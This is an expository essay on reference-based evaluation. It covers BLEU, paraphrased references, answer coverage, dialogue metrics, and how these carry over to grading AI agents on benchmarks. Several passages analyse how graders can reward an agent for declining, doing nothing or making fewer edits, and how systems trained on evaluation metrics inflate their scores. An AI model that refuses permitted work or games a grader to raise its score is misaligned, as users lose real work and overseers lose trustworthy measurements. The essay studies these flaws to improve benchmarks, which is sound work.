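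Suppose one translator writes "It is not true that the bridge is safe" and another writes "In fact, the bridge is unsafe". We can compare two candidates with these references, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The first, "It is not true that the bridge is unsafe", mixes the references and reverses their meaning. The second, "Claims that the bridge is safe are wrong", is a sound translation.

| | "It is not true that the bridge is unsafe" | "Claims that the bridge is safe are wrong" |
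|---|---|---|
| One-word matches | 9 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Two-word matches | 8 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Three-word matches | 7 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Four-word matches | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Length penalty | 1 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The false sentence gets a perfect score. Both references contain "the bridge is", so the sentence can switch from one to the other there without creating a four-word sequence that neither contains. With only the first reference, the false sentence would score 0.86 and the sound one 0.46, so adding the second reference raises only the false sentence's score. Scoring each candidate against each reference separately and keeping the higher result would prevent the perfect score, but the false sentence would still score higher, at 0.86 to 0.46. ElderBench's merged phone recordings have a similar weakness at the screens the recordings share.

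In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One reason is that very different outputs can get the same score. In the example, "Claims that the bridge is safe are right" also scores 0.46, because neither "wrong" nor "right" is in a reference. The garbled "Wrong claims are that the bridge is safe" gets the same score because the matching words stay together. If a candidate consists of ten pieces and no matching sequence of words spans two pieces, the pieces can go in any of 10! (3,628,800) orders without lowering the score.

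Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would misjudge individual sentences. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out in comparisons between systems, because BLEU scores every system the same way and the references come from translators with different styles.

Their own test supported this. Three commercial programs and two people translated the same Chinese news stories, and ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated a sample of the translations. BLEU with two references had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings. But a high correlation is easy to get with only five systems and a wide gap between the people and the machines. BLEU did at least rank the three programs in the same order as the judges.

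A BLEU score doesn't measure the proportion of translations that are valid. The better of the two human translators scored only 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. Adding two references raised the score by about a third, even though the translations stayed the same.

Papineni and colleagues also tried using one reference for each story, chosen at random from four translators' versions, and the systems ranked in the same order. They concluded that one reference per sentence could be enough for a large test, provided that the references didn't all come from the same translator.

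### When translators share habits

Different translators can still have the same habits. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested this with data from WMT, an annual conference at which many systems translate the same texts and people rate the results. In both 2018 and 2019, the English–German system with the best BLEU score was not the one people rated highest.

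Freitag and colleagues took the 2019 English–German test, with 22 systems and 1,997 sentences, and commissioned a second translation from ten professional linguists. They had other linguists paraphrase both translations. A first trial produced only minor changes, so they told the linguists to change the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

They used Kendall's τ to measure how well BLEU agreed with the human ratings. τ is the share of system pairs that the two rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

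| References given to BLEU | τ with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Original, paraphrased | 0.79 |
| Second, paraphrased | 0.77 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

Using both ordinary translations was no better than using the second one alone, but a single paraphrased reference did better than either. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so a difference of 0.01 is about one pair. The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 is therefore modest, at about eight pairs, but it matters most among the best systems. Against the original reference, the system that people rated highest had a BLEU score of 43.6, below the 46.0 of the system they rated fourth. Against the paraphrased reference, the highest-rated system scored 15.1 and the fourth-rated system 14.2.

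Freitag and colleagues blame *translationese*, the traces that a source language leaves in a translation. Translators tend to keep the order of the original sentence and translate it phrase by phrase. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the German translation also begins with the bells, while one paraphrase begins with the churches' problems. A system that follows the English order matches more of the first version than a more natural translation does.

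The matching sequences show the same thing. The winning system's most frequent four-item match with the ordinary references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases with more content, such as the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

Freitag and colleagues then compared three systems that differed in how natural their German was. The basic system learned only from sentences paired with their translations. The second passed its output through another model that rewrote it to sound more natural. The third used back-translation, which adds natural German text and machine-made English translations of it to the training data.

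| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The worst system scores highest against the original reference. Scores against the paraphrased reference rank the systems correctly, although gaps of 0.2 points are too small to prove much. The error with the original reference is stronger evidence, because the rewriting system scores almost five points lower despite an improvement that people noticed. Freitag and colleagues ask whether earlier researchers had abandoned good methods because of such scores.

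Adding paraphrases to the ordinary translations didn't remove the bias. BLEU accepts a match with any reference, and the paraphrases supplied few matches that the ordinary translations lacked, so the ordinary translations still largely determined the score. Scores based on the paraphrase alone agreed better with human judgments of the systems than scores based on the original translation, even though human raters found the paraphrase less accurate (81.8 points versus 85.3). Raters may have favored the original partly because a sentence that follows the source closely is easier to check.

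### More references or better ones?

Paraphrasing by hand is expensive, so Bawden, Zhang and colleagues used language models instead in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020). They tested the method on translations into English from the same 2019 conference. Five automatic paraphrases per sentence raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings of the systems by about 0.02 on average, and ten or twenty did no better. The best scoring methods at the conference had a correlation 0.079 higher than BLEU's.

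More varied paraphrases generally helped more, but only if they resembled what the systems produced. Most don't, because a sentence may have billions of valid translations, according to HyTER, a method for encoding all of them. Bawden and colleagues therefore looked for phrases that at least three quarters of the better systems used and the reference lacked. They generated paraphrases containing those phrases and tested them on systems that hadn't supplied the phrases. The average gain was still only 0.025.

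Bawden and colleagues also looked at individual decisions about which of two translations of a sentence was better. Adding human paraphrases corrected 8.30% of these decisions and made another 6.46% wrong, a net gain of under two percentage points. Every new reference makes more bad translations match as well as more good ones, as in the bridge example.

In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) got better results from several references than from one. They used a small set of English news sentences, each with four Czech translations of rising quality, from ordinary vendors up to academics who specialise in translation. They tested six scoring methods, including BLEU, by scoring each candidate against each reference separately and averaging the scores.

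| Reference | Average τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 0.129 | 56.5% |
| Second | 0.141 | 57.1% |
| Third (high-quality vendor) | 0.154 | 57.7% |
| Academics | 0.147 | 57.4% |
| All four, averaged | 0.166 | 58.3% |

The last column can be calculated from τ if there are no ties. The differences are small, and judging single sentences, as here, is much harder than ranking whole systems. Adding references kept helping up to about seven.

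The academics' translations were the most expensive but made slightly worse references than those of the high-quality vendor. The academics often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, so fewer word sequences matched the systems' output. For example, one system's good translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" scored from 10 to 100 on BLEU, depending on which of 13 good references Zouhar and Bojar used. The score was lowest when the reference was the best human translation.

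This seems to contradict Freitag and colleagues, who found that restructured references helped. The results probably differ because Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, while Zouhar and Bojar judged single sentences. A reference with unusual wording makes the score for one sentence very noisy. Over 2,000 sentences most of that noise averages out, but a bias towards one style remains however long the test is. The two studies also combined references differently, and Zouhar and Bojar's dataset was too small to rank systems.

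Zouhar and Bojar also worked out how to spend a limited budget. When the budget was two or three times the cost of the cheapest full set of references, buying good references for some sentences worked better than buying a second cheap reference for every sentence. With more money, several references per sentence became worthwhile. They point to an older alternative, in which a person corrects the system's own output and the corrected version becomes the reference. Every mismatch then indicates an error, because the person changed only what was wrong. An agent benchmark could do the same by having people correct the agent's actions, but they would have to repeat the work for each new agent.

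### Are references still worth having?

Language models can now judge a translation against its source text, without a reference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares such judges with older methods. The table gives averages for 14 language pairs. The system column shows how well each method agrees with people about which of two systems is better, allowing for how certain each difference is. The segment column shows how well it agrees with people about which of two translations of the same passage is better.

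| Scoring method | Uses a reference? | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3 model) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 (compares word meanings) | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (compares character sequences) | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |

GPT-4.1 was best at ranking systems, but even BLEU beat it on single passages. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis. There were fewer texts than in earlier years, and they were longer and harder. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4.1 and o3. The two TASER rows are the most useful here because they show similar judges with and without a reference. The version with a reference was 0.05 better on passages and slightly better on systems.

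References are less useful when they are poor. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human reference alone ranked first with three in which it ranked around tenth. The correlation of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 with human rankings was about 0.15 lower where the references were poor. For several judges that used no reference, the correlation was 0.11 to 0.20 higher there. Some of the judges' improvement is probably due to the languages, because the poor references were in Russian, Chinese and German, which most models handle well, while the good ones included Estonian and Icelandic.

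Translation systems now often do better than the people who write the references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT data in which annotators marked errors in the human reference as if it were another system's output. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, it ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

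Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year. For 2024 alone, the range was 19% to 48%. Many of the errors were minor, and the figures depend partly on how strict the annotators were. In the 2025 data of Lavie and colleagues, the human reference was still alone at the top in five language pairs.

Kim and colleagues also tested scoring methods by deliberately damaging references. They kept a system's translation fixed and scored it against a clean reference and a damaged one. They used seven kinds of damage, including typing errors, added sentences, reversed meanings and swapped names. A method failed if it scored the translation higher against the damaged reference. Most methods passed most of these tests, but with swapped names chrF failed in 98% of segments, and the two best learned methods, which are models trained on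 human ratings, failed in 23% and 27%. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method detects swapped names, although the two best learned methods passed in about three quarters of segments. Swapped names also changed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems with chrF, and of one to three pairs with the best learned methods.

The damaged references raised the chrF score by an average of 43 points out of 100, which is hard to explain by swapped names alone. chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, so putting a different name into the reference should lower the score or leave it about the same. The increase was also largest (49 points) for segments with the fewest names and smallest (33 points) for those with the most. Kim and colleagues' printed example suggests a cause. The original sentence, about a four-hour battery life, contains no name, but the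 "swapped" version begins with the surname Weber and rewords the rest. If many of the damaged references were also reworded, they may have been closer to the translations. The experiment needs to be repeated with only the names changed.

A test on natural errors gave less dramatic results. Kim and colleagues scored human translations of 288 English–German segments, all with no marked errors, against a second human translation of each segment. The average chrF score was 59.9 when the second translation was also clean and 52.2 when it had errors. But a method that does not use the second translation also gave lower scores when that translation had errors, 0.895 compared with 0.963. The segments with flawed references were probably harder to begin with, so the flaws may account for only part of the drop.

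### Which errors change a ranking?

Papineni and colleagues' expectation that errors cancel out can be written in terms of the match score. For an agent $\pi$, let $e(\pi)$ be the gap between its validity rate and its match score (false rejections minus false acceptances). Then for two agents

$$\mathrm{Match}(\pi_1) - \mathrm{Match}(\pi_2) = \big[\mathrm{Valid}(\pi_1) - \mathrm{Valid}(\pi_2)\big] - \big[e(\pi_1) - e(\pi_2)\big].$$

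If the errors are equal, the last bracket is zero and the match score ranks the agents correctly, however wrong both scores are. Suppose the validity rates are 90% and 85%, and the grader wrongly rejects 20% of each agent's actions. The match scores are then 70% and 65%, so the better agent still ranks first. But if the better agent often uses keyboard shortcuts that the demonstrators never used, the grader might wrongly reject 30% of its actions. Its match score would then be 60%, below the other agent's 65%. Freitag and colleagues' rewriting system dropped in the ranking in the same way.

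Recording more demonstrations won't fix this if the demonstrators share the habit. Ten people who all take the shortest route through a phone task will record the same route ten times. A benchmark designer could easily copy Freitag and colleagues' remedy by asking a second group to complete each task as differently as possible from the first recording, then checking whether the ranking of agents changes.

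The recorded action can also be worse than the agent's. AndroidControl's faulty labels are one example, and a better agent will differ from these labels more often. WMT rates the reference translation alongside the systems' translations, and doing the same for agents would show how common this problem is. Raters could see the recorded action mixed in with the agents' actions, without knowing which is which. If they regularly prefer an agent's action, the match score is penalising improvement.

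Training can also make the errors unequal. Some translation systems in the 2025 test had probably learned from the same automatic scores later used to evaluate them. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, the agreement between COMET-22, a widely used learned score, and human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's agreement with human rankings barely changed, probably because few developers still train systems to raise their BLEU scores. The OpenCUA models had a similar advantage on AgentNetBench.

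## How many recorded answers would be enough?

Recording more acceptable actions reduces false rejections, but how quickly depends on how people's choices are spread. Imagine an agent that never makes a mistake and chooses among the acceptable actions just as people do. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a person in a given state takes action $a$. The benchmark designer asks $k$ people, independently of one another, and records what each of them does. The chance that none of them takes action $a$ is $(1-p_a)^k$, so the references include it with probability $1-(1-p_a)^k$. The agent itself takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$, which makes its expected match score

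$$\mathrm{Coverage}(k) = \sum_a p_a\big(1-(1-p_a)^k\big).$$

This is the expected *coverage* of the references, the probability that they include a correct action sampled from the distribution of people's choices. The agent's validity rate is 100%, so any score below that is due entirely to false rejections. With one reference, the formula reduces to $\sum_a p_a^2$, the chance that two people choose the same action.

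The table compares two invented states. One has ten equally likely actions. The other has a long tail, with 30% of people taking the same action and the remaining 70% spread evenly over 700 rare ones.

| References | Ten equally likely actions | One common action, 700 rare ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% |
| 100 | over 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 74% |

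With one reference, the two states look almost the same. By the twentieth reference, the list for the long-tailed state almost certainly includes the common action, and each additional person mostly adds an action that hardly anyone else would take.

Because of the long tail, the match score also favours an agent that always takes the most common action. That agent would score 76% with four references and over 99% with twenty, while an agent that chooses as people do would score 23% and 31%, even though both have a validity rate of 100%.

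### A long tail in practice

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, found a tail of this kind in the correction of learners' English. They collected 50 corrections for each of 52 sentences of at most 15 words, from native speakers who were told to fix errors and leave the style alone. One of the sentences whose corrections varied most was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." Its 50 corrections include 44 different versions, and only four people wrote the most common one, which ends "of having such a disease".

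Choshen and Abend used a method from genetics to estimate how many corrections nobody had written yet. Zou, Valiant and colleagues developed it in *Quantifying unobserved protein-coding variants in human populations* (2016) to predict how many gene variants remain undiscovered. The method starts with the number of corrections that came up once, twice, three times and so on. A program then searches for the true frequencies whose expected counts in a sample of 50 best fit the observed counts.

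| Corrections that people write at least | Average number per sentence | Share of what people write |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% of the time | 8.72 | 58% |
| 0.1% of the time | 74.34 | 75% |
| Ever | 1,351 | 100% |

The last quarter is spread over almost 1,300 corrections, each of which about one person in 5,000 would write. The total of 1,351 is the least certain number here, because 50 answers contain very little information about corrections this rare. Zou and colleagues had genetic data from tens of thousands of people and still reported wide margins of error for predictions beyond 500,000. The shares for common corrections are better supported.

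With these frequencies, a perfect system that corrects as people do would match one of 20 references only about half the time. A 21st reference would add about 0.4 percentage points. Since the gains keep shrinking, reaching 60% would take more than 25 further references.

The tail could consist of mistakes, so Choshen and Abend asked three other people to judge the corrections. They judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time, and common ones only slightly more often. Most of the tail therefore seems to be valid, although the number of valid corrections is probably somewhat below 1,351. A long reference list will also contain errors, such as one person's correction of the sentence about relatives, which says that they "may have be prone to having such diseases".

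More lenient matching helps only a little. When Choshen and Abend gave credit for changing the same words as a reference, whatever the replacement, a perfect system still scored only 54% with ten references. Answers vary even more when the task is to rewrite sentences in simpler English. They estimated that there are about 2,600 versions per sentence, and that the 111 most common account for only 42% of what people write.

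If coverage were the same for every system, a designer could divide the match score by coverage to get the validity rate. A match score of 40% with 50% coverage would imply a validity rate of 80%. Bryant and Ng proposed a similar adjustment in 2015, dividing a system's score by a human corrector's. Choshen and Abend object that coverage depends on which errors a system tries to correct. A missing plural has one or two fixes, which the references probably include, but a badly chosen verb may have dozens. A system that fixes plurals and ignores verbs therefore loses less to false rejections than a person who fixes both.

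This had already distorted the results on a standard test with two references per sentence. The test uses $F_{0.5}$, which credits individual edits and puts more weight on avoiding wrong edits than on finding every error. A perfect system that corrects as people do would score only 0.42. Two existing systems scored higher, even though systems in general made far fewer changes than people.

### When doing nothing pays

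Choshen and Abend explain the caution with an inequality. A program has found a phrase that looks wrong and can either correct it or leave it alone. Let $p_{\text{detect}}$ be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, and $p_{\text{correct}}$ the probability that the program's correction would be valid. Leaving the phrase alone is more likely to earn credit when

$$p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}.$$

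The left side is the chance that the correction is both valid and among the references, and the right side is the chance that nothing was wrong.

Suppose a phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong, a program would correct it validly 60% of the time, and the references cover 25% of valid corrections. Correcting the phrase earns credit 15% of the time and leaving it alone earns credit 20% of the time, even though correcting it is three times as likely to be right as leaving it alone. Correcting scores higher on average only if coverage is above one third. A penalty for rejected corrections raises the coverage needed. At 50% coverage, correcting earns an average of 0.30 points, against 0.20 for leaving the phrase alone, but if each rejected correction loses a quarter of a point, the average for correcting falls to $0.30 - 0.70 \times 0.25 = 0.125$.

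Real systems behaved roughly as the inequality predicts. They made 96% as many changes to singular and plural nouns as the references did, but only 15% as many changes to the choice of verb. Verbs are also harder to correct, so this comparison can't show that the grading caused the difference. Choshen and Abend tested the effect of grading more directly by taking one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and selecting whichever scored highest. With more references, the selected candidates changed more words. Since the system stayed the same, this shows that a short reference list favours candidates that change less.

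An agent that can decline a request faces the same choice. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the airline's rules allow a flight change, and a 60% chance that the agent would make the change acceptably. If the reference covers 40% of the acceptable ways to do it, acting will match the reference 24% of the time and declining will match it 30% of the time. Yet acting would be acceptable 60% of the time, twice as often as declining. Declining matches more often because the grader usually treats all refusals as the same, while there are many ways to change a flight. In this example, acting matches more often than declining once coverage exceeds 50%.

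Doing nothing can also earn a passing score when the grader checks only the result. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, compares the final database with the expected one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 35%. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an untouched database counts as success. More recorded answers wouldn't help, because a justified refusal and inactivity both leave the database unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty attempt also passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

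Benchmarks still need requests an agent should refuse, and τ²-bench has many of them, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). A designer can score these separately from the requests the agent should carry out. An agent that always declines would then get 100% on the refusals and 0% on the rest. Publishing the score of a do-nothing agent next to the others would also help readers see how much of a result requires no skill.

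### Encoding billions of translations

Collecting whole answers is slow because each person contributes only one at a time. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators write interchangeable parts instead. To translate the Spanish for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator first makes a card for each small phrase. One card might contain "prime minister", "PM", "head of government" and "premier", and another the full name and the surname. Larger cards combine the smaller ones, as in "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". Four titles, two names, two ways to mention Italy and three ways to attach the name give $4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 48$ phrases from eleven short entries.

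Across a whole sentence, these options multiply. Dreyer and Marcu applied the method to 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. Native English speakers who started from a good English translation typically each encoded more than 100 million versions of a sentence, and merging all the annotators' work raised the median above 20 billion. Each annotator needed two to two and a half hours per sentence. Two or three annotators were enough, since a third changed the scores by no more than 1%. With two or three annotators, one sentence takes 4 to 7.5 hours of work, and all 204 would take roughly 800 to 1,500 hours.

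Dreyer and Marcu then checked whether these sets contained translations that other people had written independently. For each one, they counted the fewest word changes needed to turn it into a translation from the set, and divided that number by its length. The average distance was 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or roughly five and eight words in a 24-word sentence. About half of the changes were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or a different spelling of a name, and the rest were harder to predict.

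A set can contain more than a billion translations and still have low coverage, because one missing option excludes every translation that uses it. If a sentence has ten places where the wording can vary, and the annotators list eight options for each, the set contains $8^{10}$ versions, just over a billion. But if the options at each place cover 90% of what people write there, and the choices are independent, the set covers only $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, of the whole translations people write.

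Dreyer and Marcu also used the distance to the nearest translation in the set as a score and compared it with BLEU. For translations from Chinese, their score ranked five systems in the same order as human judges, which BLEU did not. The results for single sentences were mixed. For Chinese, the correlation with the amount of correction a person had to make was 0.71 for their score and 0.61 for BLEU with four references. For Arabic, it was 0.64 for their score and 0.68 for BLEU. Four references can compete with billions because both scores give partial credit, so the list only needs to contain something similar to the translation being scored.

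### Estimating what a list misses

A benchmark designer can estimate coverage from the proposals already collected. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, is simply the share of proposals that occur once:

$$\text{share missing} \approx \frac{\text{number of proposals made exactly once}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of proposals, including repeats. The formula comes from treating each person in turn as the perfect agent and checking whether their proposal is on the list made by the others. It is missing exactly when nobody else proposed it.

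Suppose 50 people handle the same flight request. Of these, 31 change the ticket, 12 ask about the fee, 4 cancel and rebook, and the other 3 each do something different. Three actions occur only once, so the estimate is that the list misses 3/50, or 6%, of what people would do. For the sentence about relatives, 40 of the 50 corrections occur once, so the estimate is 80%. Choshen and Abend also collected larger samples for two sentences in their study of simplification. Of 100 versions of one sentence, 70 occurred once, and of 150 versions of the other, 126 did, so even these larger lists missed an estimated 70% and 84%.

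*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error for a single state can be as high as about $0.62/n$ with $n$ proposals. With 50 proposals, that is a typical error of $\sqrt{0.62/50}$, or 11 percentage points. Averaging over 100 separate states cuts the random error to about one point, so it is better to spread the proposals over many states, with a few people answering for each. To learn the coverage of three references, a designer could collect four proposals for each of several hundred states and calculate the average share that occur only once.

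The estimate assumes that people make their proposals independently. It wouldn't work on MobiBench's lists, because the annotators built on shared suggestions. Incorrect responses also distort it. If two of the three unusual responses to the flight request were wrong, removing them would leave 48 responses, only one of which occurs once, and the estimate would fall from 6% to 2%.

An estimate of zero doesn't prove that a list is complete. An action that one person in fifty would take has a 36% chance of being absent from 50 proposals. More generally, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate a small missing share with good relative accuracy for every possible distribution.

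An agent can also use methods that the people don't. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that had to set the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent typed commands to the operating system instead of using the menus, and the test script rejected the result. Fifty ordinary users would probably all have used the menus. The estimate would then have been close to zero, even though the list lacked the agent's method. A designer should therefore check a sample of the agents' rejected actions by hand before relying on a list.

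### Taps and free text

A short list of recorded answers works best when the screen limits the options. MobiBench's screens average about 37 elements and roughly three acceptable actions, few enough for annotators to consider one by one. If people chose evenly among three actions, four independent references would cover 80% of their choices and ten would cover 98%.

The number of acceptable taps falls further when the instruction names the target. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a model must click a particular element and the grader accepts only clicks inside one box. They examined rejected clicks by 11 models on a widely used set of screenshots. Of the clicks that reviewers could judge, only 1.0% on mobile screens and 0.9% on desktop screens were right, compared with 14.4% on web pages. The difference is mostly due to elements that do the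 same thing, such as a product's picture and title in an online shop, which often open the same page.

When several elements on a page do the same thing, a single recorded box is a poor reference. Yuan and colleagues ran three models on a live code-hosting site and executed each click to see what it did. On the 193 instructions that fitted several elements with the same effect, the models scored 28.5% to 35.2% when judged by the box and 90.7% to 100% when judged by the effect of the click. Such cases were rare enough that scoring by effect raised overall accuracy by only about two points, but that is still more than the typical gap of 1.15 points between a new model and the best earlier one of its size.

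A program can find the missing answers for taps by trying everything. Yuan and colleagues' program clicked about 1,000 points on each page of the code-hosting site and recorded which ones had the same effect as the target. Nobody can do this for text, and a short list can leave out correct answers even when the text is only a file name. *Agentic Reward Modeling* gives an example from OSWorld-Verified, in which the agent had to identify Mount Hua in China from a photo and rename the file after it. The test accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", so the agent failed when it wrote "Mount Huashan.jpg".

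Some text, such as a booking number or a date in a fixed format, is as predictable as a tap. A single task can also include both predictable and open-ended steps, as when an agent taps a message box and then writes to a customer. A designer who estimates coverage separately for each kind of step can still score the tap against the list of recorded answers and use a different rule for the message, such as requiring the correct date and fee in any wording.

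## What did dialogue evaluation learn when references covered few good replies?

Good replies to the same message can differ in meaning as well as in wording. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) lists three sensible answers to a friend's question about watching a movie today: "Sure, Avengers infinity war is out", "I didn't finish my assignment" and "Yeah, but will it rain tonight?" If a test records one of them as the reference, BLEU gives the other two a score of zero because no two of the answers share a word.

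Dialogue researchers call this the *one-to-many problem*. In *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) attribute it to the many things a conversation leaves unstated, such as the speaker's hobbies.

Choosing an agent's action is more like replying in a conversation than translating. The original text largely fixes what a translation has to say, so two good translations mean roughly the same thing, but a conversation leaves the reply much more open. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller reporting a break-in to the emergency services. The operator could ask when it happened, ask whether anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone. These replies do different things, just as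 changing a ticket and asking about the fee do. If the only reference were one of these replies, a scorer that recognises paraphrases would still reject the other two.

Whether a reply is an acceptable substitute for the reference also depends on the conversation. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, give the replies "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" Both make sense after a suggestion to go see a movie, but only the second makes sense after a question about whether the other person has heard of any good movies recently. BLEU doesn't use the conversation, so it would compare the two replies the same way in both cases.

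### Scores that barely follow human ratings

Researchers nevertheless adopted BLEU for chatbots. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared scores from BLEU and similar methods with human ratings. The study used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one picked at random, three from different programs and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5.

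The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). BLEU-2 counts the sequences of one or two words that a reply shares with a reference, METEOR also accepts synonyms, and the word-vector score compares the average meaning of the words.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
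| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Word vectors, averaged | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. Even the Twitter correlations are probably too high. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Lowe and colleagues later collected ratings of 4,104 Twitter replies and found a correlation of only 0.04.

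Comparing the meanings of words causes errors of its own. In one Twitter conversation, someone feels sadder than ever and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. The proposed reply was "i'm just so happy for you". The volunteers rated it poorly, but its word-vector scores were high. Liu and colleagues suspect the scores were high partly because "happy" has a similar vector to "welcome", which is in the reference.

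The word-vector scores looked precise, which makes them more likely to mislead. On the Ubuntu dataset, one program averaged 0.580 and another 0.130, each with a margin of error of 0.003. A larger test would narrow the margin of error without making the score a measure of quality.

### More references and graded references

Gupta and colleagues addressed the shortage of references by paying crowd workers to write more. They took 1,000 everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, cut them off at 6,740 points, and collected four new replies at each point. In a check of 100 of these, other workers rated 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones. Each candidate reply then got the score of its closest match among the five references.

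| Score | Correlation with ratings, one reference | Correlation, five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Vector extrema (word vectors) | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The extra references also corrected a ranking that put most of the programs above people. With one reference, replies written by people had a lower BLEU-2 score than those of three of the four programs (0.051, against 0.066 for the best program). With several references, people scored 0.164 and the best program 0.106. Some of the rise in the human score may have occurred because the tested human reply and the references had the same author. The tested reply was one of the newly collected ones, and a single worker apparently wrote all four for each conversation.

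The correlation with human ratings rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that four to eight references are enough to cover the possible replies. But a correlation can also stop rising because each new reference adds very little coverage, as in the long-tailed cases above. With five references, the correlations were still below 0.3, so most of the variation in human ratings remained unexplained. Gupta and colleagues also suggest collecting more references for "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?", which has fewer likely answers.

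Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) had earlier kept bad references as well as good ones in *deltaBLEU*. They searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies that people had given to similar messages. Five raters judged how well each borrowed reply fitted its new conversation, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1. In deltaBLEU, a matching word sequence gets the weight of the best reference that contains it. For a message about people's disappointment, one reference is "the weather in russia is very cool", with a weight of −0.7. A candidate reply that contains "very cool" loses 0.7 for "cool" but gains 0.8 for "very", because a reference with a weight of 0.8 also contains "very".

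They tested how well each score predicted which of two systems people would prefer on batches of 100 replies. These correlations cannot be compared with those for single replies, because averaging over a batch removes much of the noise.

| References used | BLEU | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.343 | 0.405 |
| All | 0.318 | 0.484 |

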